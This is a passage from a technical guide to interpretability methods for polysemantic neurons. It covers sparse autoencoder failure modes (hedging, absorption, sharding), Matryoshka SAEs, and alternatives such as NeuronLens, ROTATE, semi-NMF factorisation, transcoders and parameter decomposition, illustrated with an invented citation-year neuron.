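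The clearest sign of too few latents is that the modes activate different latents in a wider dictionary for the same layer. This is easy to check if someone has already published one. Reconstruction error gives another clue. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small. Only the larger one has a latent for the phrase "make sure". Where that latent fires, squared error rises by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger one, relative to elsewhere. An analyst could compare the error on subscripts with the error on other tokens in the same way, preferably in two dictionaries of different widths, since some tokens are hard to reconstruct at any width.

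The remedy is a wider dictionary, which needs more activations to train and gives the analyst more latents to read.

### Contexts that occur together

A document with citations is more likely than most to contain statistics and LaTeX, so features for these tend to be correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a narrow dictionary can mix correlated features even when the model represents them in orthogonal directions. They call this feature hedging.

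Suppose a model has one feature for academic text and another for passages that report statistics. For simplicity, assume these passages occur only in academic text. The dictionary has a latent only for the first feature. Out of every four academic tokens, three have the first feature alone and one has both. A latent that points exactly along "academic text" has a squared error of 1 on the fourth token and none on the others. If it tilts so that statistics get about 30% as much weight as academic text, the total error falls to 0.70. The tilted latent is slightly wrong on every token, but its total error is lower because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

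A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help when the second feature occurs only with the first, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same tokens as the clean one. When Chanin and colleagues let the second feature also occur without the first, a strong enough penalty removed the hedging. For features that tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the missing feature.

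The invented feature's years, symbols and subscripts never share a token, so hedging wouldn't directly put all three into one latent. It could do so indirectly if the latent for citation years absorbs some of the "academic text" direction. That latent may then respond a little to anything in a paper, including p-values and subscripts. This would show up as one strong mode with weak responses spread across the surrounding passage.

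Chanin and colleagues also devised a more direct test:

1. Take a trained SAE and make two copies.
2. Add 64 new latents to one copy.
3. Train both copies further on the same text.
4. Measure how far the old latents' directions differ between the copies along the directions of the new ones, and subtract the amount expected for random directions.

When a feature gets its own latent, any old latent that contained part of that feature should lose that part. The researchers added a single latent to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in that direction tracks `rel`, an HTML attribute that such links use. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it occurred in every SAE tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents.

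Widening is the remedy again. The test itself is expensive, since it requires further training (250 million tokens per copy in these experiments).

### One active latent in place of two

A wide dictionary has a different problem, which is that one latent can absorb another's direction. Suppose the dictionary has separate latents for academic text and citation years, and every citation year occurs in academic text. A clean dictionary would activate both latents on every citation year. But the dictionary can instead store the sum of the two directions in the citation-year latent and leave the academic-text latent inactive on those tokens. The reconstruction is just as exact, with one active latent instead of two. The standard penalty on total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41 if the directions are at right angles.

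Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this "feature absorption" and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. In their main example, a latent in Gemma-2-2B fires on tokens beginning with "S" but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but doing so had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

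Absorption is easy to miss in the text that activates a latent. The "short" latent fires on only one word and looks monosemantic, but its output is mixed, so steering with it also adds "starts with S". The examples for the more general "starts with S" latent all fit its label, but the label wrongly predicts that the latent will fire on "short".

To find such gaps, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each first letter and looked for tokens that the classifier labeled correctly but the letter's latents did not fire on. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its direction overlapped with the classifier's. This probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents absorb the feature together or the general latent fires weakly. An analyst can also compare a latent's encoder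 weights with its decoder direction. In toy models, absorption left the general latent's decoder direction clean but gave its encoder a negative weight on the specific feature. Hedging, by contrast, changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

Absorption increased with dictionary width and with sparsity. Narrowing the dictionary reduces it but brings back hedging. Allowing more active latents helps up to a point. In Gemma Scope, the first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower L0 they missed many words starting with their letter, and at higher L0 they fired on too many words that didn't.

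### One direction divided among several latents

The opposite of a mixed latent is a set of latents that all do the same job. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The latents have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoder weights, so they write the same thing in different contexts.

One example comes from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their encoder weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.21, but their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens.

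Zhang and Wang then added each direction, at equal strength, to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both raised the logit of the same test token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects varied across prompts in almost the same way (cosine similarity 0.94). This is good evidence that the latents have a similar effect, but it is less certain that they are shards of one feature. The cosine similarity of 0.74 between their directions corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. That is much closer than random directions in hundreds of dimensions would typically be, but hardly "nearly the same". "The" and "whose" both come before nouns, so a dictionary might reasonably have separate latents for them that make similar predictions. Whether this is sharding or useful splitting depends on whether one considers "determiner" the right concept or is interested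 in possessives specifically.

The pattern is common enough to check for. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired mostly at different positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption.

Sharding can mislead an analyst who has just split a feature. If the invented feature were replaced by three latents with nearly the same decoder direction, the latents would fire in different cases but would not have three different effects. The simplest response is to group the shards and add up their activations. This requires no extra training, but it discards any real differences between the shards, so it makes sense to compare their effects on the output first.

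### The price of clean latents

These problems might seem to call for a better training method. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that some of them are the right answer to the question that training asks. The paper calls the average number of active latents the rate and the average squared error the distortion. It measures polysemanticity by how far each of the $m$ latents' directions $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is from the nearest true concept $\mathbf{v}_\ell$:

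$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i,\mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that points at one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and one midway between three concepts at right angles contributes 2/3.

The main result is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate and distortion, which is almost true by definition because a restriction only removes options. In the stronger version, if the best dictionary at a given sparsity is mixed, any monosemantic dictionary that reconstructs at least as well must use more active latents.

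The proof of the stronger version assumes that concepts are at right angles and either fully present or absent. In a monosemantic dictionary, each concept on a token then either activates its latent, adding 1 to the rate, or goes missing, adding 1 to the squared error. Averaged over tokens,

$$\text{rate}+\text{distortion}=\text{average number of concepts present}$$

If tokens contain five concepts on average and three latents are active, each covering one concept, the error is 2. A mixed latent can reduce this error by covering two concepts at once.

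Whether mixing concepts in one latent reduces the error depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose a dictionary has two latents for three concepts, and we replace the latent for citation years with one for "citation year plus academic text". In the simplest case, the error falls if citation years occur in academic text more often than outside it. Citation years nearly always occur in academic text, so the theory predicts a mixture. It predicts no mixture of citation years and p-values, because they never share a token.

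*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* attributes mixing to concepts occurring together rather than to their being correlated, and it constructs examples in which uncorrelated concepts mix and strongly correlated ones don't. Chanin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with either explanation, because the independent features that stayed separate also rarely occurred together (on 5% of inputs).

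The paper concludes that reducing polysemanticity without a trade-off requires changing the training text. For the invented feature, that might mean adding years, single letters and subscripts from outside academic papers. The resulting dictionary would fit ordinary text less well. The remedy is plausible, but the argument for it comes from a toy model, and real concepts are neither all-or-nothing nor exactly at right angles.

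The paper also used the theory to assess nine measures from SAEBench. It argues that a good measure of polysemanticity should generally fall as the limits on rate and distortion loosen. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, automated interpretability scores moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons, and no measure followed the prediction closely. This is another reason for caution about automated interpretability scores, but not a decisive one, because the theorem describes the best possible dictionary at each setting and trained dictionaries may fall well short of it.

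### Whether there is a right level of division

An analyst widening a dictionary needs to know when to stop. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely. If so, the analyst can stop once further widening no longer changes the latents much. If there is no such set, the right width depends on the task.

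Leask and colleagues argue that dictionaries don't find an ideal set of units. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller units. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, and adding latents like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

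To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 directions with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

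A meta-SAE may help identify the concepts combined in a mixed latent, and it needs only the trained dictionary, not new activations. The breakdown is incomplete, since this meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. It also doesn't prove that the model lacks a feature for Einstein, because a latent that had absorbed "scientist" and "German" would break down in the same way even if the model also had a separate direction for him.

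Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the other side. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and they prove that a dictionary with the right sparsity recovers the most common ones first. If $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ occurs and the atoms are in order of frequency, a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

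$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. An atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit. Wider dictionaries leave less out, so the recovered set grows. The guarantee is weak, though. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary 256 times as wide is guaranteed only about 16 times as many atoms. Simulations recovered a much larger share than the proof requires.

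The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- **Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes.
- **Dictionaries trained on different text should share latents.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
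- **A wide enough dictionary should contain both general features and their special cases.** For sets of word prefixes, places and species, recovery was best at the two largest sizes.

The third prediction is the most surprising because it implies that a general latent lost to splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. The table shows how often the latent for "starts with a" fired on words beginning with each of three longer prefixes.

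| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. At 131,072, the dictionary had both the general latent and the specific ones. The wider dictionaries also had more active latents per text, from 32 at the smallest sizes to 128 at the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries also used 128, so the sparsity limit was probably the main cause of the splitting.

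Peng and colleagues explain mixed latents as "molecules", combinations of atoms that a small dictionary has too few latents to represent separately. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary fires on "transform" and also on questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for the films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations, among others, and the mixed latent's direction is roughly a sum of theirs.

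The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that small dictionaries miss features. Leask and colleagues found that the latents of large dictionaries are often compounds, whereas Peng and colleagues found compounds in their smaller dictionaries that split into separate latents in the largest. Sparsity may explain the difference. Leask and colleagues kept about 35 to 44 latents active in all eight of their GPT-2 dictionaries, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. If Peng and colleagues are right, the widest of these were too sparse, and we should expect compound latents like the one for Einstein.

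But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, and the invented feature's modes are kinds of token. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds in language models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. About 30% of the latents in their 4,096-latent dictionaries also failed to persist. For now, it seems safer to choose a width that separates the modes that matter for the task, and to increase the number of active latents as the width increases.

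### Matryoshka SAEs

Ideally, one dictionary would contain both a latent for academic text and a latent for citation years, with neither interfering with the other. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to achieve this by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one, like Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 latents and trains as follows:

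1. Fix a series of sizes. Theirs are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
2. Compute all the latents' activations for a batch of tokens once, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
3. Rebuild the model's activations using only the first 2,048 latents, and record the squared error.
4. Add the contribution of the next group of latents and record the error again, until all the latents are in use.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors.

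In symbols, the loss for one activation vector is

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\big\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\big\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (There is also a small term to revive dead latents.)

This discourages absorption because absorption increases the small dictionary's error. Suppose the academic-text latent is in the first group and the citation-year latent is in a later one. On a citation year, both features are present with strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If both latents fire, the small dictionary misses only the year, so its squared error is 1, and the full dictionary has no error. If the citation-year latent has absorbed academic text, the academic-text latent doesn't fire. The full dictionary still has no error, but the small one misses both features, so its squared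 error is 2. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the full reconstruction, where absorption adds no error.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs on Gemma-2-2B with 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at changing one concept without affecting others, and their automated interpretability scores were about the same. Training took roughly 50% longer. The extra training time is worth it for someone who needs a general latent without gaps, for example to monitor all academic text.

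Nesting less clearly helps with a mixture like the invented feature. *Feature Hedging* points out that the inner dictionaries are very narrow, so they hedge more. A Matryoshka SAE therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, and the worst mixtures are likely to be among the first few thousand latents. Separate latents for years, symbols and subscripts are more likely to appear in the later groups.

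Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner dictionaries' errors less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so at the right weight the two roughly cancel, though no single weight suits every feature. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner error gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards gave the best results on several benchmarks. This leaves the smallest of five dictionaries with about 32% of the outermost weight. Results on one measure of concept removal were better with higher weights, and the researchers could not explain why.

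*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across sparsity levels or training runs.

### Choosing a remedy

The table lists the easiest checks first. A latent can have more than one of these problems, so the checks are worth repeating after each change.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
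| A classifier can't tell the modes apart from the layer's activations | The layer lacks the information | Read from another layer | A new dictionary |
| The modes activate different latents in a wider dictionary | Too few latents | Use the wider dictionary | More data, more latents to read, more absorption |
| One strong mode, with weak responses across the surrounding passage | Hedging | Widen the dictionary, or try text in which the contexts occur apart | More absorption, or a worse fit to ordinary text |
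| A general latent is silent on particular cases, where a specific latent fires instead | Absorption | Allow more active latents, or train a Matryoshka SAE | Less precise latents, or about 50% more training time and some hedging |
| Several latents have similar decoder directions but rarely fire together | Sharding | Group them and add their activations | Loss of any real difference between them |

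## Using methods other than sparse autoencoders

An SAE produces a dictionary of features for a whole layer, which may be more than an analyst trying to understand a single neuron needs. Other methods decompose something smaller, such as one neuron's weights, or larger, such as all of a model's parameters. Some only sort the examples on which a neuron fires, while others produce parts that the analyst can switch off separately.

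Existing descriptions are worth checking first. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

### Splitting a neuron by how strongly it fires

The modes of a mixed neuron might each occupy their own part of its activation range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, built a method called NeuronLens on this idea. It needs text with category labels. For each category, the method takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's activations and assigns the category the range

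$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma]$$

with $\tau$ = 2.5, which covers nearly 99% of a normal distribution. To suppress the category, the method sets the neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside that range.

Suppose the invented neuron's activations cluster around 4 for years, 2 for symbols and 1 for subscripts, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ranges are then 3.75–4.25, 1.75–2.25 and 0.75–1.25. They don't overlap, so the activation alone identifies the mode.

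The method fails if the activations are as spread out as in the earlier table of 1,000 firings. Years there average 47% of the maximum activation with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so their range covers all of the neuron's activations and suppressing it silences the neuron completely. The range for subscripts extends to about 37% of the maximum, so suppressing it would also silence the neuron on roughly 38% of years and 61% of symbols.

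Haider and colleagues found less overlap than this in the units most strongly associated with a category. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. In one test, they used a GPT-2 model trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories and tried to make it fail on one. Setting half of the coordinates to zero reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target category and 15 on the others. Setting them to zero only when their values fell within the target category's ranges reduced accuracy by 78 points on the target and 1.5 on the others.

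The results for Llama-3.2-3B were more mixed. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 91 points with the blunt method and by 66 with ranges. Ranges did much less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 7.0 to 7.9 with ranges and to 12.2 with the blunt method. Part of this advantage may come from zeroing fewer activations. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations would show how much the ranges themselves matter.

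This method suits an analyst who already has labelled examples and wants a quick intervention. It requires no training, and a histogram of activations for each mode shows whether it can work. Haider and colleagues report that it reduces side effects when applied to SAE latents, so it may help with a latent that is still polysemantic.

### Clustering what the neuron responds to

Two firings of equal strength can have different causes. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, separated them using the step just before the neuron adds up its inputs. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector that the neuron reads and $\mathbf{w}$ is its input weights, the neuron embedding is

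$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{w}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Adding up the entries gives the total that the neuron passes through its activation function (apart from a constant), so the embedding records where that total came from.

For example, suppose a neuron's weights are (1, 1, 0), a year produces the vector (3, 0, 2), and a symbol produces (0, 3, 2). Both vectors give a weighted sum of 3. Their neuron embeddings are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The original vectors have a similarity of 0.31 because they share a third entry, which has a weight of 0.

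Foote computed these embeddings for the neurons of GPT-2 small and merged examples into clusters until the clusters were too far apart to merge. The average distance, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Clustering the original vectors gave 0.31 and 0.63. Tighter clusters don't prove that the groups are meaningful, since the method uses the same distances to form them. But the method can reveal behaviours that a reader would miss. One neuron had a second behaviour about fifty times rarer than its main one, and this appeared as a separate cluster.

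Foote kept only examples with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. For the invented neuron, every such example is a citation year, so an analyst would have to sample from the whole range to see what else activates it, as with any other reading of examples. Another weakness is that the clusters depend partly on axes that may have no special role in the model. If we rotated the residual stream and the neuron's weights together, the neuron would behave exactly as before, but its embeddings would change.

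Clustering a neuron's subcircuits, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires tracing every example. Sorting a large sample with neuron embeddings before reading it takes little compute, but the embeddings don't provide a component that can be switched off.

### Rotating a neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that looks for a neuron's modes without running the model on any text. ROTATE multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector represents a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero, so the scores should have high kurtosis.

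Some evidence supports this premise. Earlier work had found neurons in Llama-2-7B that each strongly promote one concept. The median neuron in that group had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

Mixing directions lowers kurtosis. Suppose the invented neuron's output vector is an equal mix of three perpendicular directions, which promote closing brackets, comparison signs and closing braces. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, each direction gives the same score to its own ten tokens and zero to the rest. Each direction then has an excess kurtosis (the version that is 0 for a normal distribution) of about 995, while the mixture has about 328. Moving from the mixture towards one of the three directions therefore raises the kurtosis.

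Without a constraint, the search could wander off to any direction with high kurtosis, whether or not the neuron used it. ROTATE prevents this by minimising

$$L=-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{z})\big)+1-\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w})$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the original weight vector, $\mathbf{v}$ is the new direction and $\mathbf{z}$ is its list of token scores. The last two terms penalise directions that are far from the original. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, one of the values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the best compromise in this example has weights of about 0.95 on one direction and 0.22 on each of the others. It is a much cleaner direction, but not a pure one.

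The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random vector $\mathbf{h}$ and reflect $\mathbf{w}$ with it to get $\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{w}-2\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}\,\mathbf{h}$, which has the same length as $\mathbf{w}$.
2. Adjust $\mathbf{h}$ by gradient descent until the loss stops falling.
3. Save $\mathbf{v}$ as a "vocabulary channel", and hide the tokens with the most extreme scores from later rounds.
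4. Repeat with a new random vector, for 50 rounds in total.

Hiding the tokens is essential, because otherwise nearly every round finds the same direction. The search also has to exclude "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and have unusual vectors that pull the search toward them.

For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B fires positively on comparison operators in code and on text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found separate input channels for the words "negative" and "until", and output channels for "negative" and "positive", for "wasn't" and "didn't", and for "wait". These channels roughly match the neuron's positive and negative activations.

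To test whether channels predict activations, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 sentences that fit each channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the sentences that fit. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% of the SAE latents that best matched the neurons' weights and 25% for a random baseline. In the two Gemma layers, only 46% and 47% of channels passed, but the SAE latents did worse.

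In another test, a judge model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to choose the right channel description out of five. It chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for descriptions of SAE latents and 20% for guessing. This comparison is less fair, since ROTATE could choose from 50 channels per weight vector and the SAE method from only 15 latents.

For the invented neuron, ROTATE would probably work best on the output vector, because `)`, `<` and `}` are tokens. It would have more trouble with the input. It might find a channel for years, but the neuron fires only on years in citations, and the vocabulary has no separate tokens for those. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss functions that don't correspond to words, such as tracking position.

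Splitting the output vector also doesn't separate the neuron's behaviours, because the neuron adds all of its output channels whenever it fires. It therefore promotes `<` after a citation year as well as after a `p`. An analyst could delete the `<` channel from the weights, but the neuron would then stop promoting `<` in both contexts.

ROTATE is a good choice for a neuron in the middle or later layers of a model that has no published dictionary. Processing 100 neurons from one layer took less than half an hour on a single GPU. It finds the channels without data, although the descriptions in these tests also used activating examples from two million tokens of text.

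### Factorising a layer's activations

A neuron that is ambiguous by itself may be clear in combination with the neurons that fire alongside it. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for such groups. They record a layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

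$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, and its entries measure how strongly each neuron takes part. These entries can be negative because neurons' activations can be. Each column of $Y$ contains the amount of each feature present on a token. These amounts cannot be negative, so features can only add to the result.

Suppose the invented neuron shares its layer with one neuron for author names, one for statistical language and one for formulas. Four tokens, a strong citation year, a weaker one, a symbol and a subscript, might then give

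$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&2&1\\3&1.5&0&0\\0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1\\3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The invented neuron, in the top row on the left, has an activation of 2 on both the weaker year and the symbol. The matrix on the right separates these two inputs, because the weaker year contains the first feature at half strength and the symbol contains the second at full strength. The invented neuron is part of all three features, but each feature pairs it with a different neuron.

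The algorithm starts from random matrices and improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn. It keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each column of $Z$ (5% for GPT-2, which has smaller layers), so that a feature involves few neurons. Multiplying a feature by the layer's output weights gives the direction that its group of neurons adds to the residual stream.

Shafran and colleagues tested the features by steering. They added each feature to the model at seven strengths, in both directions, and had the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored each feature's 112 continuations on how clearly they expressed its concept and how fluent they were, and the researchers kept the best score. The features scored higher than SAE latents at every layer tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They often matched or outscored directions computed from labelled sentences about the same concepts.

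The comparison has limits. The factorisation produced 100 features from 200 sentences, written to illustrate 20 concepts. One set of SAE latents came from public dictionaries trained on far more varied text. The other came from SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences, which is very little data for an SAE, and Shafran and colleagues say these were hard to train. They also tested no more than 400 features. So the result shows that factorisation works well with little data, but not that it would beat a good SAE at describing a whole layer.

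Shafran and colleagues factorised activations from sentences about time and found a feature for each day of the week. The seven features shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to Thursday raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6. A core neuron would look broad, or even mixed, to someone who read only the text examples that activate it, but it has a sensible role in each day's group of neurons.

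An analyst studying the invented neuron could write or collect a few hundred sentences for each mode, factorise the layer's activations and check whether the neuron appears in three features. This is much quicker than training an SAE, but it can find only concepts that occur in the chosen sentences. It is therefore better for separating known modes than for discovering new ones.

### Imitating the layer with a transcoder

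An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, which shows what the layer represents but not how it computed it. A transcoder replaces the computation. It reads what the MLP reads and tries to predict what the MLP outputs, using a wide set of latents of which only a few are active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same kind of encoder and decoder as in a standard SAE, but train them to minimise

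$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ is the transcoder's output. The target is therefore the MLP's output instead of the input vector.

The change makes it easier to trace connections between layers. If latent $i$ writes the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a latent $j$ in a later layer reads the direction $\mathbf{r}_j$, then the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

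$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_j)$$

The activation $f_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights. Suppose the invented neuron's layer has a transcoder with separate latents for citation years and statistical symbols. If the year latent has an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.4 with some later latent, it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the symbol latent's dot product with the same later latent is near zero, the two modes feed into different computations, whatever the text.

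Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to guess what latents respond to before reading any examples. One of their cases happens to involve citations. They picked a latent in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and found a token on which it fired strongly, but kept the text hidden from themselves. They then traced which earlier latents had contributed:

- On the hidden token itself, two first-layer latents contributed strongly. Their weights showed that they respond to variants of a semicolon.
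- On the token before, a latent contributed whose weights favour years such as 1973 and 1966.
- One token earlier, there was a latent with strong connections to surnames and parts of surnames, such as "Burnett" and "kowski".
- A few tokens before that, a latent for opening brackets contributed.

A second hidden text gave a similar pattern, along with a latent for words such as "Springer" and "Accessed". Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the latent they were studying fires on semicolons between citations in brackets. They then looked at its top examples and found text such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

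The tracing had not revealed the comma before the year, so the researchers tested whether it mattered. The latent's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it. The researchers used activations on the hidden texts, as well as the weights, to find which connections mattered. The exercise is still good evidence that the connections carry real information, because the researchers committed to a guess that could have been wrong.

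They did nine such studies and counted five successes, two near successes and two failures. One success was a correct prediction that a latent would be mostly uninterpretable. In one failure, they concluded that a latent responds to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. Tracing a few texts can therefore miss modes for the same reason that reading a few texts can.

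In a separate blind rating of 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, a human rater found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. Transcoders also disturbed the model's predictions no more than SAEs with a similar number of active latents, in three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and then used the same rate for SAEs, which may slightly favour transcoders.

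The main risk is that a transcoder produces roughly the right output but computes it differently from the original model. Another latent in the same layer fires on "caught". In the real model, its activation is 20 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the values became 16 and 9, so most of the grammatical distinction was lost. An analyst who traced only the replacement model could wrongly conclude that this latent simply detects the word "caught".

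In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one latent can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. This makes circuits shorter, but the replacement's structure is less like the original model's.

A transcoder is better for finding what causes a mode or what uses it. It is less useful for studying the invented neuron itself, because the transcoder and the layer have no neurons in common. Like an SAE, it needs a large sample of activations. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on 60 million tokens.

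### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a model in its weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that the model needs only a few components for any one input. Goodfire's latest version of the method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

For the invented neuron, the input weights might be the sum of three vectors that detect citation years, statistical symbols and subscripts. On a citation year, the model needs only the first. Removing the other two changes nothing if the three vectors are at right angles, but if they overlap, it changes the neuron's activation a little, and the method needs a criterion for whether that error is acceptable.

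The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition replaced the gradients with experiments. A small network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each component $c$ on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

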